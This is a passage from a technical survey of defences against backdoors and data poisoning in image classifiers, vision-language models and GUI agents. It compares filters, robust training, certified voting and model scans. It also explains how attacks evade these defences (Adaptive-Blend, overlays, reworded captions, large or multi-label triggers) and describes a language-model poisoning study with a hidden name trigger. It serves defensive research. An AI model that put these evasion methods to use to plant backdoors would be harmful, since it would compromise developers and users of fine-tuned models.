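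Vision-language models usually have no fixed classes, so a defender can't group the training examples by class. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the model's attention instead. They consider a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. Their filter, BYE, is based on the assumption that a triggered image makes the model concentrate on the trigger and neglect the rest of the image.

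LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 tokens. BYE records how much attention the first token of the answer pays to each of them, averages this over the attention heads in a layer, and computes the entropy:

H = −Σₜ aₜ ln aₜ

where aₜ is the share of attention on image token t. If the model spreads its attention evenly, every share is 1/576 and the entropy is ln 576 = 6.36 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If one token gets 90% and the other 575 share the remaining 10%, the entropy is

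−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln(0.1/575) ≈ 0.09 + 0.87 = 0.96 nats

BYE then works in four steps:

1. It fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and computes the entropy of every training example in every layer.
2. For each layer, it fits two bell curves to the entropies. It keeps the layer only if the distance between the curves' means, divided by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), is at least 2, where σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations.
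3. It averages each example's entropy over those layers and again divides the examples into two groups.
4. It deletes the group with lower entropy and fine-tunes the original model on the rest.

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. They poisoned 10% of the training examples by adding a small black square and changing the answer to "Backdoor Attack!" Across four datasets, BYE found between 80.3% and 99.8% of the poisoned examples. The reported precision implies it deleted less than 1% of the clean ones. Attack success fell to 1.4% or less on LLaVA and to between 6.9% and 12.4% on InternVL. On one dataset, BYE left about two of 1,000 poisoned examples in InternVL's training data, which seems too few to explain the remaining 7.2% success rate.

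Using every layer instead of only the selected layers reduced BYE's precision on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, from 98.8% to 48.1%. When the threshold for selecting layers was 3 instead of 2, no layer qualified. Rong and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

### Attention to the system text

*TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) explains why BYE should fail against a full-screen overlay. A patch covers a few tokens, so a model that concentrates on it has low attention entropy. An overlay covers the whole image, so a model may spread its attention more evenly than usual to detect it. The poisoned examples can then have higher entropy than the clean ones, in which case BYE deletes the clean ones.

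Liu and colleagues' filter, TCAP, measures how much of the first answer token's attention goes to the system text, the image and the user's text, but not where in the image it goes. The system text, which is the same in every example, includes the general instructions and the markers that structure the conversation. In an invented example, an attention head might normally give these three parts 60%, 25% and 15% of its attention, but 20%, 70% and 10% when the image contains a trigger. They found such shifts towards the image in a few heads in the deeper layers, while other heads shifted from the image to the system text.

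For each head in the last eight layers, TCAP fits between one and five bell curves to the shares of attention on the system text. It picks the ten heads whose minority group of examples overlaps least with the majority. Each of these heads votes on whether an example belongs to its minority group, and a statistical model weights the votes by each head's estimated reliability. TCAP deletes an example if the estimated probability that it is poisoned exceeds 50%.

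The table compares the two filters on ScienceQA with 10% of the examples poisoned. The clean losses are calculated from the reported precision and recall. BYE's clean loss cannot be calculated where it found no poisoned examples.

| Model and trigger | BYE: poison found | BYE: clean data lost | TCAP: poison found | TCAP: clean data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, patch | 96.1% | under 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
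| InternVL2.5-8B, overlay | 0.0% | – | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, patch | 7.4% | 13% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, overlay | 14.3% | over 99% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, patch | 99.9% | 65% | 95.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, overlay | 54.2% | 59% | 93.0% | 0.3% |

With the overlay on LLaVA-NeXT, BYE deleted nearly all the clean data and kept most of the poisoned examples. The model trained on the remaining data answered no clean questions correctly, and the attack succeeded every time. BYE's poor results on patches are more surprising, since it was designed for them. Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models do not necessarily concentrate their attention on a patch as LLaVA-1.5 did.

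TCAP found between 70% and 99% of the poisoned examples when the trigger was a warp, a faint wave pattern or a change in the image's frequencies, and lost at most about 1.4% of the clean data. With the wave pattern on LLaVA-NeXT, however, using six attention heads instead of ten reduced its F1 score from 89.7% to 1.4%.

### Agreement between several rankings

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for poisoned examples without training a model on the suspect data. It relies on the idea that poisoned examples must push the model in a common direction to have an effect, so they may leave patterns across the dataset even when each one looks normal.

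To find these patterns, it uses CLIP, a public model that represents images and texts in a shared space so that a picture lies close to a matching caption. One of TraceGuard's six features compares the text of example i with the texts of the ten most similar images:

S(i) = (1/10) · Σⱼ similarity(textᵢ, textⱼ)

A photo of a cat captioned "a dog on a lawn" would score low, because the most similar photos probably have captions about cats. Other features measure how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit its neighbours better.

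TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It then chooses how much data to treat as suspicious. For each candidate share p, such as 5% or 10%, it calculates c, the average count inside the suspicious group minus the average outside, and picks the share with the highest value of

p · (c − 2)

Suppose the top 5% of examples have an average count of 4 and the rest average 0.3. The value is 0.05 × (3.7 − 2) = 0.085. If extending the group to 10% lowers its average to 2.5, the value drops to 0.1 × (2.2 − 2) = 0.02, so TraceGuard selects the top 5%. It can then revise the group by looking for phrases the examples share or for a sharp drop in one of the features.

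Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard deleted an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It deleted at least 90% of the poisoned examples in every set-up, but also as many as 16.2% of the clean ones. In 13 set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after retraining.

A defence can remove about 90% of the poisoned examples and still fail to stop the attack. Against ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons only the text, TraceGuard deleted 91.3% of the poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, deleting all the poisoned examples reduced the success rate to 1.55%.

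TraceGuard also deletes data when there is no poison, removing 5% to 10% of three clean datasets and 20% of a clean mixture from several sources. Li and colleagues tested it against an attack called BadCLIP++ at several poisoning rates. At each of the four rates below 5%, it deleted 10% of the data but found none of the poison. In the main experiment, it found all of the BadCLIP++ poison, even though the figures imply a poisoning rate of only about 0.3%. The rest of the dataset therefore seems to affect the result as much as the poisoning rate does.

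### Checking labels with CLIP

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP to check the training data of image classifiers. Their method, CGD, gives every example two scores:

S_CLIP = −ln(probability CLIP gives to the label)

S_model = −ln(probability the suspect model gives to the label after five rounds of training)

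If a stop sign is labelled "speed limit" and CLIP gives that label a probability of 0.01, S_CLIP is 4.61. A correct label with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11. A high S_CLIP therefore suggests a dirty-label attack. A clean-label attack leaves S_CLIP normal, but the model learns the trigger quickly and becomes unusually confident, so S_model is low.

CGD treats an example as suspicious if it is in the top 10% for S_CLIP or the bottom 10% for S_model. It treats an example as clean only if it is outside both the top 20% for S_CLIP and the bottom 20% for S_model. These shares are fixed, so CGD flags at least a tenth of the examples even in a clean dataset. Like some other defences, it uses the suspicious examples to train the model out of the backdoor instead of discarding them.

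On CIFAR-10, average attack success over eleven attacks fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Xu and colleagues report the final model's behaviour but not the share of poisoned examples found, so it is hard to tell how much the filter contributed. The method depends partly on CLIP recognising the images. On a dataset of house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, one attack still succeeded every time. The other two attacks tested there succeeded at most 8.6% of the time, because the suspect model's own score still revealed them.

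### Adaptive-Blend and poisoned examples that blend in

Qi and colleagues showed that poisoned examples don't have to form a separate group. Their attack, Adaptive-Blend (which Mo and colleagues tested under the name Adap-Blend), leaves the correct labels on some triggered training images. The model therefore can't fit the data by relying on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the picture. As a result, the representations of poisoned images reflect ordinary content as well as the trigger, and they mix with those of clean images.

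The correctly labelled examples would normally weaken the backdoor too, but using the complete trigger only after training offsets this. The partial triggers in the training images also differ from one another, which scatters the poisoned examples. Qi and colleagues report that their attacks got past the existing filters based on latent separability, with a high attack success rate and a negligible loss of clean accuracy. Those filters included recent ones reported to have almost perfect recall.

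Correctly labelled triggered examples can also confine a backdoor to chosen source classes, so that the trigger causes fewer accidental errors elsewhere. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) used them this way and found that the backdoor also became substantially harder to detect in a finished model.

Another option is to measure separation differently. Poisoned and clean images may merge in the last layer but still take different paths through the earlier layers, which would explain why TED-LaST, the run-time detector that follows an image through the layers, did well against Adap-Blend. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers can easily defeat measures based on clusters or distances, and they propose another measure of latent separability. But BARBIE identifies backdoored models,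 so a developer whose model is flagged still doesn't know which examples to delete.

Another defence uses evidence from outside the suspect model's representations. Adaptive-Blend still needs some wrong labels, which CLIP might detect even if the suspect model represents poisoned and clean images similarly. Xu and colleagues did not test CGD against Adaptive-Blend, but they did test it against a clean-label attack with randomly masked and faded triggers, similar to Adaptive-Blend's partial ones. After CGD, this attack succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. Some triggered images escaped the filter, but they contained too little of the trigger to sustain the backdoor. Another attack, which mixed two classes in one image to confuse CLIP, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time.

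The evidence for the vision-language filters is weaker. When Rong and colleagues placed several patches in each image to spread the model's attention, BYE still found 88.6% of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the attack succeeded only 1.16% of the time, but the clean loss rose from about 0.1% to 2.6%. The overlay in the TCAP experiments damaged BYE much more, although nobody had designed it to evade the filter. Liu and colleagues did not test TCAP against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might use correctly labelled triggered examples to keep attention closer to normal, but neither group tested this.

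Li and colleagues gave their simulated attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. When the attacker changed both the images and the wording in BadCLIP++, TraceGuard found only 1% of the poison, but the attack then succeeded only 8% of the time even without a defence. In an attack on image retrieval, using two alternative wordings was enough to reduce the share of poison found from 100% to 12.7%, and attack success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. The new wordings did not weaken this attack. Without a defence, it succeeded 33.9% of the time on average, compared with 26.5% for the original, although the results varied widely between training runs.

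### Would these filters delete clean GUI data?

BYE can treat concentrated attention as a warning sign in photographs because most questions require the model to look at much of the picture. But an agent that has to tap a button should concentrate on that button. BYE's black square is one-sixteenth as wide as the image's shorter side, so at the centre of a square image it touches four of LLaVA's 576 tokens. A small button could also cover four tokens. If the model puts 90% of its attention evenly on those four, the entropy is about 2.21 nats, whether they contain a trigger or the button.

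An entropy filter such as BYE could fail on screenshots in two ways. Suppose a clean dataset contains taps with an average entropy of 2.2 nats and scrolls with an average of 5.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The distance between the groups is 3.3/√(0.64 + 0.64) = 2.9, which is above BYE's threshold of 2, so BYE would delete the taps. If the dataset contains only taps, the poisoned and clean examples might have such similar entropies that no layer passes the threshold and BYE finds nothing. This second failure could plausibly occur with the attack by Ye and colleagues, which trains the model to point at a patch.

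None of the papers on BYE, TCAP or TraceGuard tests GUI data, so the size of the problem is unknown. It may be smaller than these examples suggest, because BYE measures attention at the first token of the answer. For an agent, that token may be a word such as "click", and the model's attention might not concentrate on the button until it writes the coordinates.

The closest evidence comes from DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents whose answers are often short phrases in one part of the page. After BYE filtered the data, InternVL2.5's score on clean questions fell from 57.2 to 13.8. But the poisoned images in that test had overlays, which also caused BYE to fail on photographs, and Qwen3-VL's score did not fall. The drop is therefore consistent with the worry about small targets but does not establish it.

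TCAP seems better suited to screenshots because it doesn't depend on whether the model looks at one button or the whole screen. On DocVQA, it reduced the overlay's success rate to between 0.3% and 2.8% with almost no loss of clean performance. The risk is that examples of a rare but legitimate action, such as a long press, could shift attention between the system text and the image and form a minority group of their own. TraceGuard's neighbour features could produce false positives for a different reason, because two screenshots of the same app can look almost identical while their instructions and coordinates differ completely.

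A developer could run each filter on a GUI dataset known to be clean and count the examples it wrongly deletes, by type of action and size of target. A developer could also borrow CGD's idea and check the labels with a trusted grounding model, whose predictions should differ from the false coordinates in the attack by Ye and colleagues. But even the unpoisoned Qwen2-VL-7B missed about a fifth of ScreenSpot's elements, so deleting every example where the prediction and label differ could remove a similar share of the clean data. The check would also miss VIBMA, which leaves every instruction and answer unchanged.

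## Training that resists poisoned data

A developer who cannot find every poisoned example can instead change how the model learns. Robust training means learning from data that may contain poison without learning the backdoor. Adversarial training has a similar name, but it starts from data the developer trusts and adds deliberately altered images with correct labels, so that the model handles altered inputs better later.

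### Using the speed at which a model learns a trigger

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the data). For six of the nine, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger gives the model one simple cue to learn, whereas many of the clean images in a class are difficult to learn.

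Deleting the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs doesn't solve the problem. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss at that point, and a powerful attack may need only 50 or 100 of them. If the developer waits longer, many clean examples reach a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore widens the gap first and then makes the model unlearn the trigger:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, ABL replaces each example's loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ is 0.5. Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up.
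2. ABL sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 epochs, it minimises the average loss on the other 99% minus the average loss on the isolated 1%.

A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the label a probability of about 61%, since e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. In the first stage, the loss on clean examples tends to stay near that level, while the loss on poisoned examples quickly falls below it. In the last stage, the minus sign means the model is trained to get the isolated examples wrong.

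If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, ABL isolates at most a tenth of the poisoned images and trains normally on the rest. The defence can still work because poisoned images usually share a target class, so breaking the link between trigger and class on a few hundred of them weakens that link for all of them.

ABL reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% under ordinary training to 7.69%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. An attack using a faint overlay still succeeded 16.23% of the time, perhaps because clean photographs can contain similar patterns. Unlearning also worked better than deletion in one test, where a patch attack succeeded 3.04% of the time after ABL, compared with 11.21% when Li and colleagues discarded the most suspicious 20% of the data and retrained from scratch.

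An attacker can try to evade ABL with a trigger that the model learns slowly. Li and colleagues argue that this would make the attack less effective or require more poisoned examples. Later work suggests that these drawbacks can be small. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) compared five defences that rely on early learning of the backdoor, including ABL. All five failed against Adaptive-Blend at every poisoning rate, because Adaptive-Blend includes correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger, which slow the model's learning of it. The number of target classes also matters. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), the loss on poisoned examples dropped rapidly only when the attack had a single target class. With ten, it was higher than the loss on clean examples.

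Developers usually build GUI agents by fine-tuning a pretrained model, and during fine-tuning the model may not learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) measured learning speeds when only the fine-tuning data was poisoned. The model learned patched examples at about the same pace as clean ones and examples with an overlay more slowly.

### Diverting the backdoor

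Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also exploit the simplicity of triggers, but they let part of the model learn the backdoor and then throw that part away. Their method, Trapping and Removing (TR), adds a short decoy branch that runs from the image straight to the final classifier, alongside the main network. During training, the two branches make a joint prediction:

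P(x) = w_m · P_m(x) + w_d · P_d(x)

P_m and P_d are the probabilities from the main network and the decoy, and the two weights add up to 1. In the first epochs, the decoy learns the trigger faster than the main network but learns much less about ordinary images.

This head start didn't last when Zhu and colleagues trained the two branches with no further measures. The main network learned the backdoor too, and five attacks succeeded 90.79% of the time on average. TR therefore adds loss terms that push the two branches towards different internal representations and different predictions. Other terms keep the decoy on the course it took in the previous epoch and steer the main network away from that course. Once the decoy has learned to predict the attacker's label for images with the trigger, the main network has to predict something else.

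The decoy also picks up some easy clean images, which the main network needs to learn before the decoy disappears. TR handles this with the weights:

w_m = E_m / (E_m + E_d)

where E_m and E_d are the entropies of the two predictions. The less certain branch gets the larger weight. If the decoy is already sure of a cat (entropy 0.1) and the main network is not (entropy 0.9), the main network gets a weight of 0.9 and most of the training signal. After training, the developer deletes the decoy.

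In Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), from 2024, the developer plants a harmless backdoor during training to compete with any backdoor in the poisoned data. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes the harmless backdoor as overriding the attacker's. When the model is in use, the developer adds the harmless trigger to every image. The model then outputs a shifted label, such as the next class in the list, and the developer shifts it back.

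Zhu and colleagues compared the methods against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 classifier. They gave PDB 10% of the training data as clean seed examples but gave none to TR and ABL.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.50% | 94.54% |
| ABL | 83.65% | 28.22% |
| PDB | 81.70% | 1.50% |
| TR | 93.44% | 0.44% |

PDB's accuracy was 91.16% on a slightly different network, so its loss of accuracy here may be partly due to the set-up. TR increased training time by about 27%, from 1,052 to 1,332 seconds, in a test on a smaller network. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on poisoned ImageNet photographs, TR also reduced attack success from 97.27% to 0.08%.

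TR can be sensitive to the size of the decoy. On the smaller network, a decoy with two blocks of layers reduced the attack success rate to 1.33% for WaNet's warps and 1.06% for a trigger that varies with each image. With one block or three, these attacks succeeded between 65% and 87% of the time. Zhu and colleagues give a rule for choosing the size, and suggest adjusting it when new attacks appear. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they can't tell whether an adjustment helped.

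A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee the right answer here either. Zhu and colleagues traced one poisoned training image through both branches. The decoy gave the attacker's label, and the main network confidently chose a third class, which was also wrong.

They also tested three attackers who knew the defence and the network's design but could supply only the training data. Each attacker used their own surrogate network to compute a faint trigger for each poisoned image.

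| What the attacker tried to do | Attack success before TR | Attack success after TR |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the learning of poisoned images | 99.99% | 0.00% |
| Stop the decoy from learning the trigger | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Make poisoned images resemble clean ones internally | 80.84% | 1.90% |

These results are less reassuring than they look, because the "before" figures appear to come from the attacker's own surrogate network. Zhu and colleagues explain the results by saying that a trigger tuned on one network loses its effect on another that starts from different random weights. If so, an undefended network trained afresh might also have resisted the triggers. A harder test would use a trigger that any network is slow to learn. The warping and varying-trigger attacks provide some evidence on this, because both include correctly labelled triggered images, but the ten attacks tested did not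 include Adaptive-Blend.

### Making the trigger inconsistent

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed RobustIT to stop vision-language models from relying on any fixed pattern. The method, described in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, is for developers who fine-tune only the word embeddings and a small adapter between the image encoder and the language model.

The first part of RobustIT varies the inputs. For each image x and instruction t, it makes an altered image A(x), with changed colours or a horizontal flip, and an altered instruction B(t), with missing words or synonyms. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

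total loss = usual loss + α · (‖H(x) − H(A(x))‖² + ‖E(t) − E(B(t))‖²)

H is the adapter's representation of the image, E is the representation of the words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the model can satisfy the penalty by representing the dog. The penalty is harder to satisfy if the model's response depends on the exact colour and position of a patch.

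The second part damps sharp activations, because Xun and colleagues found that triggers produce unusually strong responses in a few of the adapter's channels. RobustIT keeps a running score g for each channel:

g ← β · g + (1 − β) · b

where b is minus the channel's average strength in the current batch, and β controls how slowly the score changes. The method keeps the half of the channels with the highest scores, which are the quietest ones, and suppresses the rest. If four channels had average strengths of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 4.0, it would keep the first two.

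Xun and colleagues fine-tuned Otter, a model whose language component has about 1 billion parameters, on data in which 1% of the examples were poisoned. They measured attack success on two sets of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MSCOCO.

| Attack | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, after | MSCOCO, before | MSCOCO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 13.9% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 0.9% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 26.7% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 0.9% |
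| Blended (overlay) | 90.6% | 0.8% | 95.4% | 0.9% |
| SSBA (hidden, varies by image) | 84.8% | 0.0% | 81.4% | 0.9% |
| FTrojan (optimised pixels) | 60.9% | 0.1% | 60.5% | 1.1% |
| TrojVQA (image and text) | 99.0% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.9% |
| VLTrojan (image and text) | 97.2% | 3.4% | 99.1% | 0.4% |

The patch and the wave pattern barely worked before the defence, so their near-zero success rates afterwards are weak evidence that RobustIT works. The other five results are stronger evidence. RobustIT didn't harm captions on clean images, and it added 14% to the training time.

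It is less clear why the method works. In a separate test against VLTrojan, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 81.92%. Varying the inputs alone reduced it to 3.28%, damping alone to 7.96%, and both together to 0.58%. But the figure for damping alone matches the result of a run with β set to 1. According to the formula, the score never changes at that setting, so the method would suppress the same channels whatever their activations were. Some of the benefit may come simply from having fewer active channels.

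An attacker can defeat input variation by using poisoned examples that show the trigger patch in several colours and positions. The model then learns a response that survives those changes, so RobustIT's alterations no longer break it. The same tactic worked against the purifier ShrinkPad. Xun and colleagues tested RobustIT against seven existing attacks, none designed to evade it.

The attack by Ye and colleagues on GUI agents already puts its patch in a random place on each screenshot. The horizontal flip could also harm a GUI agent, because RobustIT penalises the model for representing a screen and its mirror image differently. That matters little for captions, but an agent has to know whether a button is on the left or the right. A developer could keep the colour changes and drop the flip, but would lose some of the variation.

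### Guarantees from voting

ABL, TR and RobustIT offer experimental results, and a new attack can always overturn those. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a proof by splitting up the training data:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k separate parts. The rule looks only at the example itself, for instance at the sum of its pixel values.
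2. The developer trains k classifiers, one on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same data always gives the same classifier.
3. All k classifiers vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins.

Suppose that 151 classifiers vote for "stop sign" and 90 for "speed limit". An attacker who adds one example to the training data can affect only the part it lands in, and so can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. In general, the number of changes that the vote can withstand is

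⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here the result is 30 either way. After 30 added examples, "stop sign" still wins by at least 121 to 120, whatever the examples look like.

The proof also holds for triggered images if the trigger doesn't fool classifiers trained on clean data, a condition Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. The certificate shows only that the poison didn't change the answer, and a trigger that acts as an adversarial example can cause a wrong answer without poison.

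A certificate of 30 covers far fewer examples than an attacker might add. Poisoning 5% of 50,000 images means 2,500 examples, more than eighty times as many. Altering an image counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so the certificate covers only 15 altered images. To guarantee an answer against 2,500 added examples, the winning class would have to lead by at least 5,000 votes. The developer would therefore need at least 5,000 classifiers, each trained on about ten images.

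More classifiers make larger certificates possible, but each classifier gets less data and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi trained 50 classifiers with a combined clean accuracy of 70.16%. The median certificate was nine, meaning that at least half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified against nine changes to the training set. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the median certificate to five. Handwritten digits need much less data per classifier, and 3,000 classifiers trained on them reached an accuracy of 93.36% and a median certificate of 509 changes, still under 1% of the training set.

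Wang and Feizi reduced the computation needed for voting by making each network narrower as the number of networks grew. Training 16 of these networks on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-size network, but classifying 50,000 images took about six to eight times as long. Even a unanimous vote among 16 networks can certify an answer against at most eight changes to the 1.28 million training pictures.

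Later methods have improved on these certificates without closing the gap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several classifiers in a controlled way, which gives stronger guarantees from the same data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided that the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. If so, better voting can probably add little, and larger certificates will have to come mainly from models that need less data.

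*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) solves an optimisation problem exactly, rather than using voting, to determine whether poisoned data could change the outcome of an ordinary training run. Such problems tend to become much harder to solve as they grow, so the method would be difficult to apply to a large vision-language model.

To use voting with GUI agents, a developer could count clicks on the same button as the same vote. But if all the agents started from the same downloaded model, the certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor already in that model could control every vote.

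### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where mixing more clean data into poisoned fine-tuning data strengthened the poison's effect instead of weakening it. They studied two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, using text alone, and a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

In the main text experiment, the poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt requesting a list mentioned the name Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary number lists, whose prompts mentioned other names or none, the model gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

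The image experiment is closer to a visual backdoor attack. The poisoned examples were 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without that patch. The classifier mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s, and adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. It almost always labelled patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, with or without the added digits, so the added digits spread an existing backdoor to new classes.

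Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the hidden German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

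L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q says how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 with no clean data. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1), it rises to about 0.76.

The kind of clean data therefore matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. Adding clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s to the digit data, instead of more digits from 0 to 4, lowered the error rate to 6.2%. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened a backdoor and others in which it made no difference.

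Nobody has reported this effect in a vision-language model trained on screenshots. But a GUI dataset could easily provide the contrast, because it contains many ordinary screens from the same apps and tasks as the poisoned ones. A developer who fine-tunes a test model on one supplier's data and finds no backdoor should therefore repeat the test on the full mixture of training data.

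## Scanning and repairing a model after training

Someone who downloads a model without its training data can still scan the model for signs of a backdoor, or try to repair it without knowing whether it has one.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Suppose a user wants a clean classifier to label every picture "stop sign", and may cover part of each picture with the same pattern. The pattern would normally have to cover a large area. If the classifier has a backdoor for "stop sign", a pattern the size of a sticker is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this difference into a scan. For each label k, they search for the smallest pattern that forces the model to give that label:

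minimise over m and τ: Σ L(f((1 − m) · x + m · τ), k) + λ · |m|

As in the earlier formula for patches and overlays, τ is the pattern and the mask m sets how much of it shows at each pixel. The sum runs over the user's clean images x, and the loss L is low when the model answers k. |m| is the total of the mask's values, which equals the number of pixels covered if the patch is solid. The scan adjusts λ during the search so that the final pattern makes the model answer k on more than 99% of the images.

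The result is one mask size s for each label. The user then calculates how unusual each size is:

index(k) = |s_k − median(s)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The scan flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median size.

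Take a ten-class model with mask sizes of 8, 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 55, 58 and 60. The median is 48.5. The distances from it are 40.5, 8.5, 6.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 6.5, 9.5 and 11.5, and their median is 6.5. For the first label,

index = 40.5 / (1.4826 × 6.5) ≈ 4.2

which is far above the threshold. No other label has an index above 1.2.

Wang and colleagues scanned six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the scan flagged 23 harmless labels along with the one the backdoor targeted.

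The pattern the search finds can differ from the attacker's trigger. In two models whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the pattern was in a different part of the image from the trigger and was six to eleven times smaller. It still set off the backdoor, so the scan worked, but a user could not rely on it to show what the real trigger looks like.

An attacker can hide from the scan with a large trigger. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask for the target label no longer stood out once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14. Backdoors for many labels also defeat the index, because small masks are then no longer outliers. If five of the ten masks in the example had sizes from 8 to 12 and the other five stayed between 50 and 60, the median would be 31 and the smallest mask's index only about 0.7. On the traffic signs, detection became very difficult once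 more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors.

### Ignoring what normally defines a class

Even a clean model can produce a small mask, because some classes have such distinctive features that a small pattern can imitate them. Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), which Yang, Miller and Kesidis proposed in 2025, makes the search less likely to use those features. The search can still reach a backdoor's target class through the trigger, but other classes become much harder to reach.

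CSO first learns which internal features matter for each class, using as few as ten clean images per class. It looks for a mask v such that the classifier recognises the class from the masked features and fails on the features left over. It then adds a penalty to the scan:

C(z) = average over clean images x′ of the class of max(0, cos(h(z), v · h(x′)))

Here z is an image with the candidate pattern, h gives the output of the last convolution layer, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. When the scan tests the label "dog", the penalty is high for a pattern that works by imitating a dog and low for an unrelated patch.

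The penalty can be added to several scans. Yang, Miller and Kesidis tried it on Neural Cleanse and on MMBD, which searches for an input that maximises the gap between one class's score and the next highest. The table shows how often each scan gave the correct verdict on CIFAR-10. For a backdoored model, a correct verdict also had to name the target class.

| Models scanned | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse + CSO | MMBD | MMBD + CSO |
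|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 72% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| Patch | 90% | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| Overlay | 82% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
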